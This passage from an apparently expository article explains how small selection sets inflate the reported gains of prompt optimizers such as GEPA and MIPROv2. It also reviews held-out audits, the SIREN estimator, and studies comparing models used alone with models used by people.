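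Accepting a rewrite only when it appears to improve accuracy adds further bias. If a rewrite truly lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measurement has a standard error of 5 points, the rewrite will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain averages 2.6 points.

Hu and Tang found that harmful rewrites were common when they ran the optimizer with several models and tasks and scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions. On TREC, 75% to 100% of first-round rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting instruction. In later rounds, across all tasks, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace.

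They checked the model on the same runs by choosing winners on some of the 600 questions and measuring the winners' lead on the rest. The predicted share of the lead that was real differed from the observed share by 0.034 on average when they used the actual distribution of true effects, and by 0.064 when they assumed a normal distribution. When they chose winners on 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead was real. The model therefore describes the noise well, but an ordinary user couldn't make the same predictions because they require hundreds of extra held-out scores.

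### The pre-registered runs

Hu and Tang then tested what happens over a whole search. They wrote down the design and hypotheses before the first run, which makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of the 336 were complete.

The main experiment tested the 1.5B model on TREC, GSM8K and Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories), and the 7B model on TREC only. For each of these four combinations, it ran the basic optimizer eight times with 16, 64 and 256 selection questions, and also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

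The table shows average results after 20 rounds. The real gain is the improvement over the starting instruction on held-out questions.

| Model and task | Inflation with 16 / 64 / 256 questions | Real gain with 16 / 64 / 256 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 |
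| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four cases and just missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). The most misleading result was also on Banking77, where the selection score with 16 questions rose by 12.5 points during the search while accuracy on new questions fell slightly.

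Using 16 times as many questions cut the inflation by a factor of between 4 and 13. Ordinary sampling error would fall by a factor of 4, and the formula for one round suggests why the inflation can fall by more. When luck is large compared with the real differences between prompts, the expected luck falls by the same factor of 4. The reduction approaches a factor of 16 when luck is small, because the better prompt also wins more often.

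Inflation keeps growing over the rounds, but more slowly in later ones. With 16 questions, and after subtracting the starting instruction's own inflation, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. Hu and Tang suggest that this happens because of what they call lock-in. Once an instruction has been accepted partly by luck, its score on those questions is hard to beat, so later rewrites need either a real advantage or even more luck. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. In the first round, the average gain of an accepted rewrite was too high by 9.1 points, close to the 9.0 that the model predicted. When the current instruction had itself been accepted based on the same questions, the gain was too high by only 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that the model predicts for fresh questions.

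### Attempts to reduce the luck

Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules for accepting rewrites, which could keep out bad rewrites that would otherwise get in by luck. With 16 selection questions, none of the rules improved the final result overall.

A significance test accepted only three rewrites in 32 runs, because 16 questions are rarely enough to show that one prompt is better than another. On TREC, its final score was 7.4 points below the basic optimizer's for the 1.5B model and 12.3 points below for the 7B model. A second rule chose the winner on half of the questions and required it to win again on the other half. Its final score was 1.6 points lower than the basic optimizer's on average, with a standard error of 1.2. The most elaborate rule used results from earlier runs to estimate how good a typical rewrite is, and accepted a new one only if its expected true gain was positive.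 Its final score was 2.1 points lower, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 0.1.

The elaborate rule did beat the basic rule by 0.77 points per decision on fresh questions, mainly by accepting fewer rewrites. Lock-in may explain why this advantage disappeared over whole runs, since the basic optimizer already accepts fewer rewrites when the current instruction has a lucky score. Drawing new selection questions every round would prevent lock-in, but in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, the real gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when the optimizer reused the same questions. Each method had only three runs in that comparison.

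Using more selection questions always reduced the inflation but didn't always lead to better prompts. More accurate scoring can't help much if the optimizer rarely writes a better prompt. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 questions raised the real gain by 10.5 points for the 1.5B model and 6.4 for the 7B model. On GSM8K the increase was 1.6 points, well within the noise, and on Banking77 no size of selection set produced a real gain.

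### GEPA and MIPROv2

The basic optimizer keeps only one instruction at a time, so its problems might not carry over to more sophisticated optimizers. Hu and Tang therefore also tested GEPA and MIPROv2. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026, answered the questions, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts. The table compares the gain on the selection set with the real gain on 600 held-out questions, averaged over five runs. The GEPA figures are for a search budget of 1,000 scored answers.

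| Optimizer and task | 16 questions: reported gain | 16 questions: real gain | 256 questions: reported gain | 256 questions: real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 questions, GEPA's reported gain was about twice the real gain on TREC and more than 15 times the real gain on Banking77. A reported gain is the difference between two selection scores, and both can be wrong. On TREC, the final prompt scored 14.1 points too high, and the starting prompt happened to score about 5.5 points too low. With 256 questions, the reported gain on TREC was slightly smaller than the real one.

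GEPA's real gains were about the same whether it used 16 questions or 256 to select prompts. A small selection set makes each choice less reliable, but testing each candidate takes fewer scored answers. In longer runs of 2,250 scored answers, GEPA collected 91 prompts on average with 16 questions and 9 with 256. The real gains on TREC were 18.5 points with 16 questions and 19.0 with 256, so the wider search seems to have made up for the noisier choices. The reported gains were 45.0 points with 16 questions and 17.0 with 256.

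The noisier choices still hurt performance. In the TREC runs with 16 questions and the smaller budget, GEPA had found a prompt that scored on average 4.9 points higher on the held-out questions than the one it returned. Part of that difference is also luck, because Hu and Tang identified the better prompt by its held-out score. With 256 questions, though, the difference was only 0.2 points.

MIPROv2 writes its instructions in advance, so a smaller selection set doesn't give it more instructions to choose from. On TREC, using 256 questions instead of 16 roughly doubled its real gain but took 16 times as much scoring. With 16 questions, six to nine prompts also tied for the top score in three of the ten runs, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting prompt.

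Reported gains were least reliable when there was little left to improve. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from a prompt it had already optimized, again with 16 selection questions. The reported gain was 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Someone who tunes a good prompt on a small selection set could keep seeing large reported gains without getting a much better prompt.

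Hu and Tang point out that Agrawal and colleagues measured GEPA's published gains on separate test sets, so none of this means that those results are inflated. The scores that tend to be too high are the ones GEPA uses to choose a prompt, which users also see as the record of its progress. Users can correct a reported gain with a small set of new questions, as "Estimating what the search delivers on new questions" explains.

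### Larger models and longer tasks

Hu and Tang tested short classification and arithmetic tasks with fixed scoring rules. The models answering the questions had at most 7 billion parameters, and the largest model writing prompts had 27 billion. The winner's curse doesn't depend on model size, but its magnitude depends on how noisy the scores are and how much the candidates differ, so the figure of 13 to 20 points may not apply elsewhere. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that winners' scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of harder multiple-choice questions, averaged about 1 to 3 points above their reference values.

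*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, with selection sets of 14 to 32 questions. In 12 of its runs, the optimized prompt beat the starting prompt on the selection set, but in 3 of those it did worse than the starting prompt on the test set. On a task about the legal definition of hearsay, for example, GPT-4o-mini gained 12 points on the selection questions and lost 2 on the test questions. The optimizer also read the selection questions after the first round, so some of the difference may come from overfitting to those questions. The test sets were small too, and a 2-point loss there is a single question.

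The best evidence from a stronger model comes from Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used GEPA to tune a GPT-5.4 agent that searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. Each report gets a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of its citations, or 0 if its answer is wrong, and language models do much of the judging. On the 24 selection tasks, the average score rose from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 held-out tasks about other topics, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, so the real gain was 0.079 instead of 0.202. GEPA chose from only seven prompts, but the 24 tasks covered just 12 topics, so they probably provided less independent information than 24 unrelated tasks would.

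Lumer and colleagues concluded that this gap came from choosing among prompts with a small set of tasks and noisy judges, not from memorization. Answers that GEPA had copied from the training tasks made up nearly half of the winning prompt, but they didn't raise the agent's score when it was run on those same tasks.

Leaked answers can inflate a score substantially. When *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* deliberately gave its optimizer the test questions as feedback, accuracy on those questions was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when it withheld them. That difference of almost 22 points is larger than the average inflation in any of Hu and Tang's four pre-registered settings.

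## Estimating what the search delivers on new questions

Someone who plans to run an optimizer can't know in advance which prompt it will return, but they can estimate how well the returned prompt will do on average. This is the procedure score. If B is the search budget and p̂(B) is the prompt that the optimizer returns, then:

procedure score at B = E(a(p̂(B)))

As before, a(p) is the accuracy of prompt p on new questions. The expectation averages over the optimizer's random choices and over the development sample, meaning the training and selection questions the optimizer happens to get. Zhang and colleagues use the same definition and describe it as the performance of a rule, which is to run the search with this budget and deploy the resulting prompt.

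Suppose half of all runs return a prompt with a true accuracy of 70% and the other half return one with 50%. The procedure score is then 60%, although no run produces a prompt with that accuracy. A developer who will deploy the prompt from a finished run needs that prompt's own accuracy. The 60% is useful to someone who is choosing an optimizer or a model and will run the search again on other questions.

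### Score against budget

The procedure score depends on the search budget, so reporting it fully takes a curve of score against budget. Selection scores misrepresent this curve. If an optimizer always keeps the best prompt so far on the same questions, its selection score can never fall, even when the extra searching finds only lucky prompts. In Hu and Tang's GEPA runs on TREC with 16 selection questions, more than doubling the budget raised the reported gain by about 6 points but didn't raise the real gain.

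A larger budget can also bring real improvement. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), two models had 24, 36 or 48 hours to improve the pipeline around an agent. Both models' overall scores rose with each increase, so an evaluator who stopped at 24 hours would have underrated them. GLM-5.2's validation score rose steeply up to 36 hours and then leveled off, while Qwen3.7-Max's rose steadily throughout.

The budget also needs a clear unit, because the same number of scored answers can involve very different numbers of calls to the prompt-writing model. With 1,000 scored answers, Hu and Tang's GEPA runs made around 40 such calls when they used 16 selection questions, but only 3 to 5 when they used 256. Evaluators should choose the budgets before they see any held-out scores, because reporting only the budget with the best held-out score would bring back the winner's curse.

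### One held-out set

The estimate that takes the least compute comes from running the optimizer once and testing its prompt on held-out questions. This gives an unbiased estimate of that prompt's accuracy, with a standard error of about 2 points for 600 questions and an accuracy near 50%. It is also an unbiased estimate of the procedure score, since the run is a random draw from all possible runs, but that standard error doesn't include variation between runs. When Hu and Tang's basic optimizer tuned the 1.5B model on TREC, the real gain had a standard deviation between runs of about 8 points with 16 selection questions and about 2 points with 256.

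To measure a gain, an evaluator should test the starting prompt and the optimized prompt on the same m questions. The standard error is then:

standard error of the gain = √((d − g²)/m)

Here g is the gain and d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two prompts gets right. If d is 20% and g is 6 points, the standard error is 5.5 points with 64 questions and 2.6 points with 300. Testing each prompt on a separate set of 64 questions would give a standard error of about 8.8 points for accuracies near 50%.

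Hu and Tang tried to correct inflated gains by scoring the starting instruction and the one the optimizer had reached after 19 rounds on a small audit set of questions that the search had never used. With 64 audit questions, this takes only 128 extra answers, a tenth of the number used by a search with 16 selection questions. The table shows the average error of the estimated gain, followed by its typical (root-mean-square) error.

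| Source of the estimate | 16 selection questions | 64 selection questions | 256 selection questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selection set itself | +10.8 / 15.5 | +6.1 / 9.0 | +1.8 / 4.7 |
| 64 audit questions | 0.0 / 5.7 | −0.1 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 6.7 |
| 128 audit questions | −0.1 / 4.4 | −0.1 / 4.9 | 0.0 / 5.1 |

With 16 selection questions, the 64-question audit removed the bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The real gain in these runs averaged 6.2 points, so an audit of this size can show that a reported gain of 17 points is far too high, but it can't confirm that a 6-point gain is real. With 256 selection questions, the audit was less accurate than the optimizer's own figure, which was only slightly biased and came from four times as many questions.

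The audit questions must have new content, not just new ID numbers. Hu and Tang separated their questions by ID number and later found 12 TREC questions whose exact text was also in the search pool. No run's search had used more than two of its 600 held-out questions, and removing the duplicates didn't change the conclusions.

A moderate gain can be hard to confirm, as a study of forecasting prompts shows. Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, had an optimizer try 100 prompts on 112 yes-or-no questions about future events, then tested the leading prompts on 230 others. The score measures how close the model's probabilities come to the Metaculus community's forecasts. Answering 50% every time earns 0, and matching the community exactly would have earned 38.8. GPT-4.1 scored 21.5 with an optimized prompt and 15.0 with the prompt Metaculus normally uses. The 90%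 intervals overlap, at 17.5 to 25.5 and 8.7 to 21.3 respectively.

Overlapping intervals don't show that the gain is zero. If the two scores were independent, the 90% interval for the gain would run from about −1 to 14 points. But both prompts were tested on the same questions. If they tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, a paired comparison would give a narrower interval, which might exclude zero.

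Wilson's results also varied between models. For GPT-4.1 Nano, the two leading prompts scored 0.4 and 11.7, compared with −6.4 for the usual prompt. DeepSeek-R1 did best with the usual prompt, scoring 20.3, compared with 16.3 and 18.1 for its two optimized prompts. With one search per model, we can't tell whether DeepSeek-R1 gains nothing from this optimizer or just had an unlucky run.

### Which questions the error covers

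The right standard error depends on which questions the score is meant to describe. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues work out the standard error for benchmark accuracy and for generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, 2026).

For benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the test's own questions, the one source of uncertainty is that the model may answer the same question differently next time, and asking each question many times removes it. Generalized accuracy also depends on which questions happened to be on the test, and repetition can't help with that. If a test has m questions and the model answers each one r times, then:

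variance of estimated generalized accuracy = b/m + w/(m × r)

Here b measures how much the chance of a correct answer differs between questions, and w measures how much the results vary when the model answers the same question repeatedly. Only w contributes to the standard error of benchmark accuracy. Suppose a model gets 60% on 200 questions, with b = 0.18 and w = 0.06. With one answer per question, the standard error is 1.7 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.5 for generalized accuracy. With ten answers per question, it falls to 0.5 points for benchmark accuracy but only to 3.0 for generalized accuracy.

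The usefulness of repetition therefore depends on the task. NIST compares two tasks from BIG-bench Hard on which the tested models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, the models were less consistent on each question and the questions differed less in difficulty, so repeated answers would add more precision there than on the table questions.

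Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that estimates a difficulty for each question, much as PromptEval does. On data from 22 leading language models, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions.

The procedure score is a form of generalized accuracy, so its error has to include variation from the choice of questions. None of these formulas applies to kinds of questions that the benchmark doesn't contain.

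### Repeated splits and repeated runs

A single held-out set wastes data, because questions used to choose the prompt can't also be used to test it. Repeated splitting lets the same question serve both purposes in different splits. The evaluator first scores each prompt on the search's final shortlist, using a pool of questions that the search didn't use. A program then divides the pool at random, picks the best prompt on one half, and records its score on the other. It repeats this with new divisions and averages the recorded scores. Nearly all the computation goes into scoring the shortlist, since the splits reuse the same answers.

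When Zhang and colleagues tried this on MMLU-Pro, using ten splits instead of one reduced the average error from 1.28 points to 0.56. The benefit of adding splits soon levels off, because they all use the same questions. In simulations of a related method, five splits gave an interval 22% narrower than one split did, and ten splits narrowed it by only another 4%.

Splitting can't show how a second search would have turned out, so the evaluator has to run the whole optimizer several times, with different development questions and random seeds. Suppose the runs have a standard deviation of 8 points and share a held-out set with a standard error of 2 points. An estimate of the procedure score then has a standard error of about 8.2 points from one run and about 3.5 from the average of eight. At DSPy's figure of $2 for a typical run, eight runs would cost $16.

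Nested cross-validation can estimate what the search delivers on new questions when questions are scarce. Zhang and colleagues divided 1,101 law questions into five parts and held out each part in turn. For each held-out part, they ran the search four times on questions from the other four parts and tested each returned prompt on the held-out part. The prompts returned by the 20 searches averaged 32.4%.

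### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues propose a cheaper method called SIREN, which needs only one search. It uses repeated splits, but instead of picking the best prompt on the scoring half, it gives every shortlisted prompt a weight. If prompt i scores sᵢ on that half, its weight is:

weight of prompt i = exp(sᵢ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ))

K is the number of prompts on the shortlist, and τ is the temperature setting. SIREN then takes the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half and averages the results over ten splits. To get an interval, it calculates how much each question contributes to the result, both directly and by changing the prompts' weights, then randomly reweights the questions 2,000 times.

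The weights help when two prompts are nearly tied. A change in a single answer can then switch the winner, and standard formulas for intervals become unreliable. In simulations with close ties, 95% intervals based on picking a winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. Intervals based on smooth weights contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then tested SIREN on the Math and Law questions of MMLU-Pro with two optimizers, random search and DSPy's MIPROv2. For each subject and optimizer, they tested 44 cases, combining eleven open models with four budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. They compared SIREN with reporting the highest score on the shortlist. The table shows each method's average error in points and how often it was right about whether tuning beat the default prompt.

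| Subject and optimizer | Highest score: error | Highest score: right direction | SIREN: error | SIREN: right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | 21 of 44 | −0.01 | 42 of 44 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | 33 of 44 | −0.05 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | 15 of 44 | +0.08 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | 40 of 44 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 |

The comparison behind this apparently decisive win heavily favors SIREN, because the "true" values came from applying SIREN's own weights to 100,000 random splits of the same scores. An average over ten such splits will naturally be close to an average over 100,000.

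The weights also don't reflect how most developers would choose a prompt. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 1, and the scores lie between 0 and 1, so the weights are almost equal. Two prompts that score 0.40 and 0.30 get weights of about 52% and 48%, which gives a weighted accuracy of 35.2%, close to the plain average of 35%. A developer would deploy the prompt that scored 0.40. In one of the Math cases, the prompts that DSPy found for the model Yi-1.5 had a weighted accuracy of 16.1%, while the default prompt and the best prompt on the shortlist both scored 19.6%. By SIREN's measure, tuning lowered accuracy, but a developer who kept the best prompt would probably have lost little or nothing.

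In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare each method with its own target instead. The average error over all 176 cases is 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both get the direction right in 165 cases. Most of the apparent error in the highest score therefore came from comparing it with a target other than its own.

The winner's curse may still inflate the highest score, though, because the appendix treats the observed scores as the prompts' true accuracies. A prompt that was lucky on these questions therefore counts as a good one. For ten equally good prompts that each get a quarter of the 1,251 Math questions right, the formula in "How much of the gain is luck in the search" gives an expected inflation of 1.3 to 1.9 points.

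Another simulation is a fairer test because all its prompts are equally good and both methods estimate the same quantity. With 50 prompts and 500 questions, the highest score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its 95% interval contained the true value 49% of the time, compared with 94% for SIREN's interval.

SIREN therefore handles uncertainty well but, at temperature 1, estimates the wrong quantity for a developer who will deploy one prompt. A lower temperature would help. At 0.1, which Zhang and colleagues used in their simulations, the two prompts in the example get weights of 73% and 27%, and at 0.01 the better one gets nearly all the weight. The problem with ties returns and gets worse as the weight concentrates on one prompt, but a slightly too narrow interval seems a smaller flaw than estimating the shortlist's average. SIREN also treats the finished search as fixed, so its interval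 doesn't include the variation between runs.

### Spending the same compute on repeated answers

An optimizer uses a lot of compute. A simpler way to turn compute into accuracy is to have the model answer each question several times and then choose its best answer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether searching for a better pipeline beats this alternative at the same budget. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model completes by typing commands. The search rewrote the prompts, tools and other parts of the pipeline over five rounds. The alternative kept the starting pipeline and made five attempts at each task.

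When the model had to judge its own attempts, repeated attempts solved 72.3% of tasks on average. The rewritten pipelines solved 67.4%, slightly less than the 68.2% for a single attempt with the starting pipeline. When both methods could use the tests that decide whether a task is solved, repeated attempts solved 82.0% and the rewritten pipelines solved 69.7%. That gap is misleading because the 82.0% counts a task as solved if any of five attempts passes, while the 69.7% is for single attempts. By the any-of-five standard, the rewritten pipelines reach 79.0%.

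Wang and colleagues also ran the search on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose a pipeline, and tested it on the remaining 34. The starting pipeline and the rewritten ones both averaged 63.2%. With only 34 test tasks, each task counts for about 3 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

A search also has to run only once, and matching budgets in this way doesn't account for that. Hu and Tang's basic optimizer used 1,280 scored answers with 16 selection questions. Answering every question five times instead of once takes four extra answers per question, so the search would use less compute after 320 questions, provided the optimized prompt isn't much longer. For a product with thousands of users, a prompt that performs only as well as repeated answering could still be the better choice.

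Repeated attempts don't always score higher, either. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games whose rules the player has to discover, Wang and colleagues let the model rewrite its pipeline while it played. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 this way and 43.3 when it spent the same number of actions refining its play with a fixed pipeline. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. Each pipeline was specific to one game, so the scores don't estimate how well a pipeline would do on a new game.

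### What to report

Hu and Tang recommend reporting a held-out score and its standard error next to the selection score. Readers also need to know what search produced the score and what baseline it improved on, because a weak baseline such as "Classify the question." can make any optimizer look good.

The baseline should also run under the same conditions as the optimized prompt. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the same starting instruction scored from 61.0% to 64.3% on the same 600 GSM8K questions in different runs. They had turned off random sampling, but the way a server groups requests can still change a model's answers.

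The table lists what a report should state, with one of Hu and Tang's GEPA experiments as an example.

| Item | What to state | Example: GEPA on Banking77 |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | What the optimizer could change, and which model wrote the prompts | One instruction for Qwen3.5-4B, written by Qwen3.8-27B, with a fixed list of labels |
| Search budget | Scored answers, calls to the prompt-writing model and number of runs | 1,000 scored answers and around 40 calls per run, five runs |
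| Selection data | How many questions chose the prompt, and what else the optimizer saw | 16 selection questions and 256 training questions |
| Held-out result | The score or gain on new questions, and whether its error covers questions, runs or both | A gain of 1.2 points on 600 questions, with a standard error of 1.7 across runs (the selection score rose by 18.8) |
| Unoptimized baseline | The starting prompt on the same held-out questions, ideally with a good handwritten prompt and repeated answers at the same budget | "Classify the customer message." |

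## Estimating what users get

The held-out score of an optimized prompt is a good estimate of the performance a developer will get from that prompt on similar questions. It can be a poor estimate for someone typing into a chat window, because most people don't have the labelled examples, automatic grader and hundreds of scored trials that an optimizer uses.

Ordinary users also wrote and tested prompts opportunistically rather than systematically in earlier research cited by *PEDAL* (2026), a paper that describes a public archive of tested prompts for science teaching.

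### How much judgment matters

The motivated-user score depends on how well people can tell good prompts from bad ones, which they usually have to do by judging a few answers. Suppose the prompts people write for some task have an average true accuracy of 60%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A person writes several prompts, tries each on three new questions and keeps the one that seems to get the most right, breaking ties at random.

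The table shows the approximate true accuracy of the prompt they keep. In the first column, the person judges answers correctly 70% of the time, and in the second, they always do. The third column is for an optimizer that scores each prompt on 100 questions with an answer key.

| Prompts tried | Three questions, 70% of answers judged correctly | Three questions, all answers judged correctly | 100 questions with an answer key |
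|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| 10 | 61.2 | 62.9 | 70.5 |
| 100 | 61.4 | 63.1 | 77.1 |

A person who tests each prompt on only three questions soon stops benefiting from extra attempts, because many prompts produce three correct answers and the person can't tell which of these prompts is best. Someone who tries 100 prompts this way ends up with a worse prompt than an optimizer that tries three prompts. If the person also misjudges three answers in ten, trying 100 prompts gains them 1.4 points.

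### Three kinds of user

A casual user asks once and takes the reply. Their expected accuracy is the average score across prompts, provided the prompts are messages that such users really write, including ones that leave out something important.

A persistent user rewrites the request, compares the replies and perhaps asks a second model, but has no answer key. The first two columns of the table apply to this user, who can expect slightly better results than the casual user.

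A company with test data tunes one template on labelled examples and puts all its traffic through it. It has everything the optimizer has, so the procedure score is a reasonable forecast of its results. But the labelled examples need to resemble what customers send. If the examples are complete and well written and the customers' messages aren't, even a properly held-out score will be too high. (People who want to misuse a model are a separate case, which "When the score is used for a risk threshold" covers.)

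### The same model with and without a person

The clearest evidence on casual users comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

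When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group named relevant conditions more often than the people using models and chose the right course of action about as often.

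The transcripts show that accuracy was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations, partly because people left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely. Second, people often failed to use the correct suggestions they received. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant tested the model's suggestions without an answer key by holding back a symptom and later checking the suggestions against it.

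This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of prompt quality. The models tested alone were given every fact in the scenario, while participants decided what to mention, and no group received a well-designed template. The data are also from autumn 2024, and today's models are much better.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) made a closer comparison by using the same questions for models and people. They took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and recruited 650 people online for their main study. Each person chatted with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b to find the answers, and earned 10 cents for each correct one.

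GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points on average when the prompt contained only the question and answer options. Its lead fell to 9 points with people in the conversation, or 5 if they had first tried the question on their own. Someone choosing a model for these users based on the first result would therefore overestimate the benefit of the stronger one. The models' scores differed from people's results by an average of 21 points when the models had to answer with a single letter, and by 10 points when they could answer freely.

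Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which a person submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a related but different question or left out a number. These errors seem to have come more from what people wrote than from how they judged GPT-4o's answers. The percentages are approximate because another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations.

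The problem with these messages was mostly their content, since informal wording does little harm when all the facts are included. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 60 medical cases. With an exam-style prompt, the models gave an acceptable recommendation 81.8% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases as messages from patients, keeping all the facts, the figure was 78.7%. When they ended the same messages with a request for a single-letter answer, it was 84.4%.

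The difference between the last two figures may partly reflect the scoring. Two language models rated each written answer on a four-point scale and disagreed on 11.5% of the answers. Informal wording raised or lowered results by about 3 points, while people in the study by Bean and colleagues did about 60 points worse than the models at naming conditions. The studies used different cases and models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that omitted facts and poor judgment matter far more than style. An optimized instruction can't supply a symptom the user never mentions, but it can tell the model to ask about symptoms.

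### Trials with novices and professionals

More recent trials tested newer models and longer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult questions and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with mid-2025 models were right about 17% of the time, compared with 5% for those with only the internet.

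The models often scored higher alone than people did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, while people using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. People using models scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, with 27.8% against 21.1%, but a few participants had found questions from that test online.

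Most participants who used models tried to verify the output, but they were overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time. Those who deferred to the models more tended to do better, which suggests that participants' judgment was part of the problem. But Zhang, Knight and colleagues didn't test the models on the participants' own prompts, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from prompting and how much from judgment. They also compared people against the best of several models, which makes the models look somewhat better than if one had been chosen in advance. They assigned only 47 of the 57 participants at random; the other ten alternated between working with and without models.

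*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a physical laboratory. After four hours of training in how to use language models, 153 novices worked on practical tasks over eight weeks. Of those who then had access to models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

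People who used the models more weren't clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task that enough people completed to analyze. Participants may have needed more skill at prompting, as Hong and colleagues suggest, but the trial can't show whether they did. Someone can get an excellent answer and still make a mistake with a pipette, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

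Trials with medical students and professionals gave mixed results:

- In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students diagnosed a set of cases. Those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. People with some training can evidently benefit a great deal, but the comparison doesn't reveal how much a better prompt would have added.
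- In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (2026), access to a model made teams of students neither faster nor more accurate in simulated emergencies. Observers suspected that poor prompts and too much trust in the model were to blame, but the researchers didn't measure the quality of the prompts.
- In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), 103 clinical officers in Kenya used a record system with or without help from a model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without, and the difference wasn't significant after adjustment. Treatment failure is rare and depends on much more than the accuracy of an answer, so this trial reveals very little about prompts.

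A trial could isolate the effect of prompt quality by giving some people a blank chat window and others a tuned template, with the same model and questions. Researchers would score both the model's replies and people's final answers. The difference in reply scores between the two groups would show the effect of the template, and the gap between reply scores and final-answer scores would show how much people lose by misjudging what they read.

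### Right once, usually or every time

An accuracy score averages over questions and usually over runs, which suits someone who asks many unrelated questions once each. It doesn't show whether a question would get the same answer if asked again. For *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School asked GPT-4o each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times. They applied three standards for counting a question as passed.

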